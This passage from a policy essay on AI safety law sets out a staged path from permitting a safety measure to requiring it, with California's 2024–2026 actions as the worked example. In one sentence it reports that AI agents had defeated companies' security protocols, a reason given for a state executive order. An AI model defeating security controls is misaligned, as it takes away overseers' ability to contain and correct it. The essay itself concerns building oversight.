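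Review dates help too, but they should work differently for certificates and statutes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they change, and that a major release or serious incident trigger a new review. A statute should stay in force until the legislature replaces it, unlike the EU's temporary permission to scan messages.

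### Moving from one rule to the next

Where the right rule is uncertain, a legislator can begin with the lightest one and fix in advance what would justify a heavier one.

| Step | What the law does | Sign that it is time to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Removes the ban or publishes clear guidance | After a set period, firms that blamed the law still don't use the measure |
| Protect | Limits liability only for firms that use the measure | Firms register for the protection, but use stays flat |
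| Pledge with a date | Names each firm, its target and an outside body to publish results | A firm misses an interim target, or a large firm refuses to sign |
| Require | Makes the standard most firms already meet binding, with a date for a harder one | Use is almost universal, but the harm isn't falling |

If the last sign appears, a different measure is needed, because a bigger penalty can't make a weak measure work. Somebody also needs to collect a figure for each sign from the start, and every firm needs to count it in the same way, which firms didn't do for the EU's statistics on message scanning.

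California has followed roughly this path without planning it. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025 and ordered state agencies to develop safety rules in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). One reason given for the order was that AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols (State of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*). Two months after the order, the state proposed mandatory standards. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

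Taking the steps one at a time would be too slow for AI. If each step lasted a year, the duty would take effect after three years, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. A legislature can avoid most of the delay by passing all four steps in one statute. The permission and the protection would start immediately, firms would have six months to make a pledge, and the duty would take effect on a fixed date unless an outside body confirmed that, say, 95% of new models already met the standard.

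Officials can also prepare while the legislature debates. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom plans an order that would let agencies fast-track new AI regulations. Britain's testing defence shows how much time this could save, since it still has no regulations months after the Act came into force.

Containment should start at the fourth step because there is no ban to lift and little liability to limit. Threat sharing should start at the first step, and may not need to go further if developers warn one another well. For outside tests, the certifying bodies that California is setting up could make the fourth step practical within a year or two, if the state finds enough people who know how to test the models and don't already work for their developers.
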